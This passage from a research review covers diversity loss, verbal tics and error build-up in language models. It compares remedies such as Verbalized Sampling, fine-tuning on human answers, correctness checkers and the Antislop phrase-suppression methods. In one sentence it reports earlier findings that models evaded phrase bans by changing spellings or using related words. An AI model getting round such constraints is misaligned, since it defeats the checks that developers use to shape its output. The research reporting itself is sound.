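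The two studies also measure different things. Karouzos and colleagues sampled separate replies to a plain prompt, which is what a hundred parents get when each asks for one story. Verbalized Sampling measures what the model can produce when it sees its other answers and is told to vary them. The two approaches can give very different results. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for one travel destination produced 2 different places, while a single request for a distribution produced 35. The title of another paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), makes the same point more generally.

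The narrow default remains in the weights, but a developer can partly work around it by having the model write five hidden replies and showing one at random. This requires generating about five times as much text per reply. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) supports the distinction between working around the default and changing it. It changed the default by putting some of the base model's layers back into a post-trained model, and found that this and Verbalized Sampling complemented each other.

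Researchers still disagree about how much variety prompts can recover. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once narrowed the gap with the base model but didn't close it. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changing prompts and sampling was not enough for book reviews and code. Dierking and colleagues trained some models so one-sidedly that they could no longer follow, or even recognise, the other side's values. These results better support the claim that the prompts tried so far cannot fully restore variety than the claim that its loss "cannot be addressed".

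### Changing the data

Springer and colleagues also tested how much the variety of a model's output depends on the variety of its SFT data, by training models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The number of topics in the data had much less effect on annotation-anchored models.

Human-written data can make a narrow model's answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares how often two of a model's answers to the same question match with how often two people's answers do. If people split evenly between two options, their answers match half the time. A model that picks one of those options 90 percent of the time gives matching answers 82 percent of the time, or 1.64 times the human rate.

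On three large opinion surveys, three of four small models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four came within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Training on only a little data could make the ratio worse. For the model that started closest to the human level, it rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering. On programming problems, two of the models started out more varied than people, and training on human solutions made them less varied.

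This appears to conflict with another result from Springer and colleagues, that more SFT examples reduce variety. The difference is probably in the examples, since more data pulls a model closer to the variety of that data, whether wide, as in a national survey, or narrow, as in a set of assistant replies. Skobelev and colleagues used only human answers, so their results don't show what share of a mixture has to be human, and survey answers are very different from conversations.

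Karouzos and colleagues recommend using several teacher models to generate synthetic data, but leave a direct test to future work. A cheaper option is to get more variety from one teacher. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics questions with each of several prompts, then trained three small models on worked answers to them. Training on questions from a plain prompt lowered average accuracy from 32.8 to 30.6 percent. More varied questions raised it to 34.3 percent when they were written in lists and 36.1 percent when they were produced with Verbalized Sampling.

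An outside check on synthetic samples targets errors more directly. Fithian and colleagues describe an early version of this approach, STaR (2022), which generates solutions, keeps the correct ones, retrains the original model on them and repeats. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers about bread are right, and a checker passes 95 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. The checker keeps 665 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so the share of errors falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent. Keeping earlier data limits the build-up of errors, but removing existing errors requires a check like this.

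The checker doesn't select for variety. If 90 percent of the correct answers give the yeast as the cause, about 90 percent of those it keeps will too, and it will also keep any "Great question!" at the start. Checking doesn't always make much difference within a single round, either. Fithian and colleagues compared training on all solutions with training on only the correct ones and found a fairly small difference in coverage.

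### Suppressing repeated phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared models' stories with human writing and found that Gemma 3 12B used the name Elara about 85,000 times as often as people do. They then developed two methods to suppress such patterns.

One method suppresses listed phrases while the model writes. When a phrase appears, the program goes back to where it began, makes its first token less likely and lets the model continue differently. The ban can be partial, so the model can still write "tapestry" when a user asks for an essay on tapestries. The method removed all 8,000 listed patterns without lowering a model judge's quality score, but it cut writing speed by 69 to 96 percent. Always blocking the first token of each phrase, which also blocks every other word that begins with that token, reduced quality to 28 out of 100.

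The other method trains the model to avoid the listed phrases. Each training example stops just before a listed phrase, with the phrase's first token marked as worse and several alternatives marked as better. A penalty limits changes to the model's scores for the rest of the vocabulary. On Gemma, this removed 83 to 92 percent of the patterns, while quality stayed within 1 percent of the original and variety of vocabulary stayed between 95 and 102 percent of the original. DPO on the same pairs removed 80 to 82 percent and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. The tests included long stories written over several turns, but not ordinary conversation with a user.

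These are the best results for any remedy against tics, but they measure only listed patterns. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work in which models evaded bans by changing spellings slightly or using related words. A deeper limit is that changing the words can leave the subject of a story the same. In their own example, the training replaces "Elara" with "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" or "Isolde" after "Once upon a time, Princess", so the story is still about a princess.

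Filtering out creature words, as OpenAI did, may not remove a chatbot's habit of using creature metaphors, because a chatbot that can't write "goblin" can still write "spreadsheet imp". To check whether the habit is gone, a developer would need a reader or a model judge to look for any needless creature metaphor, including those that aren't on any list.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Remedy | Verbal tic | Diversity loss | Rising error | Tested on |
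|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation-anchored training | No reason to expect help | Large gain | Little change | Stories, chat prompts |
| TOFU loss | Not measured | Gain | Single answers sometimes worse | Stories, instructions, mathematics |
| Training on successive different solutions | Not measured | Large gain | Single answers slightly worse | Code |
| DivPO | Helps with overused names | Gain | Not measured | Invented people, stories |
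| Verbalized Sampling | Can leave it in place | Gain, but not in the default | Helped when it wrote training data | Writing, questions, simulated donors |
| SFT on human answers | Not measured | Reached the human level | Not its aim | Surveys, code |
| Phrase suppression | Large gain | Vocabulary only | Little change | Stories |
| Checking for correctness | None | None | Direct help | Mathematics, code |

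A developer whose chatbot has several of these faults also has to decide in what order to fix them. Training on successive different answers, for example, uses new text from the same model, so it could bring back a phrase that an earlier filter had removed. It would make sense to widen the range of answers first, then discard the wrong ones, and search for repeated phrases last.
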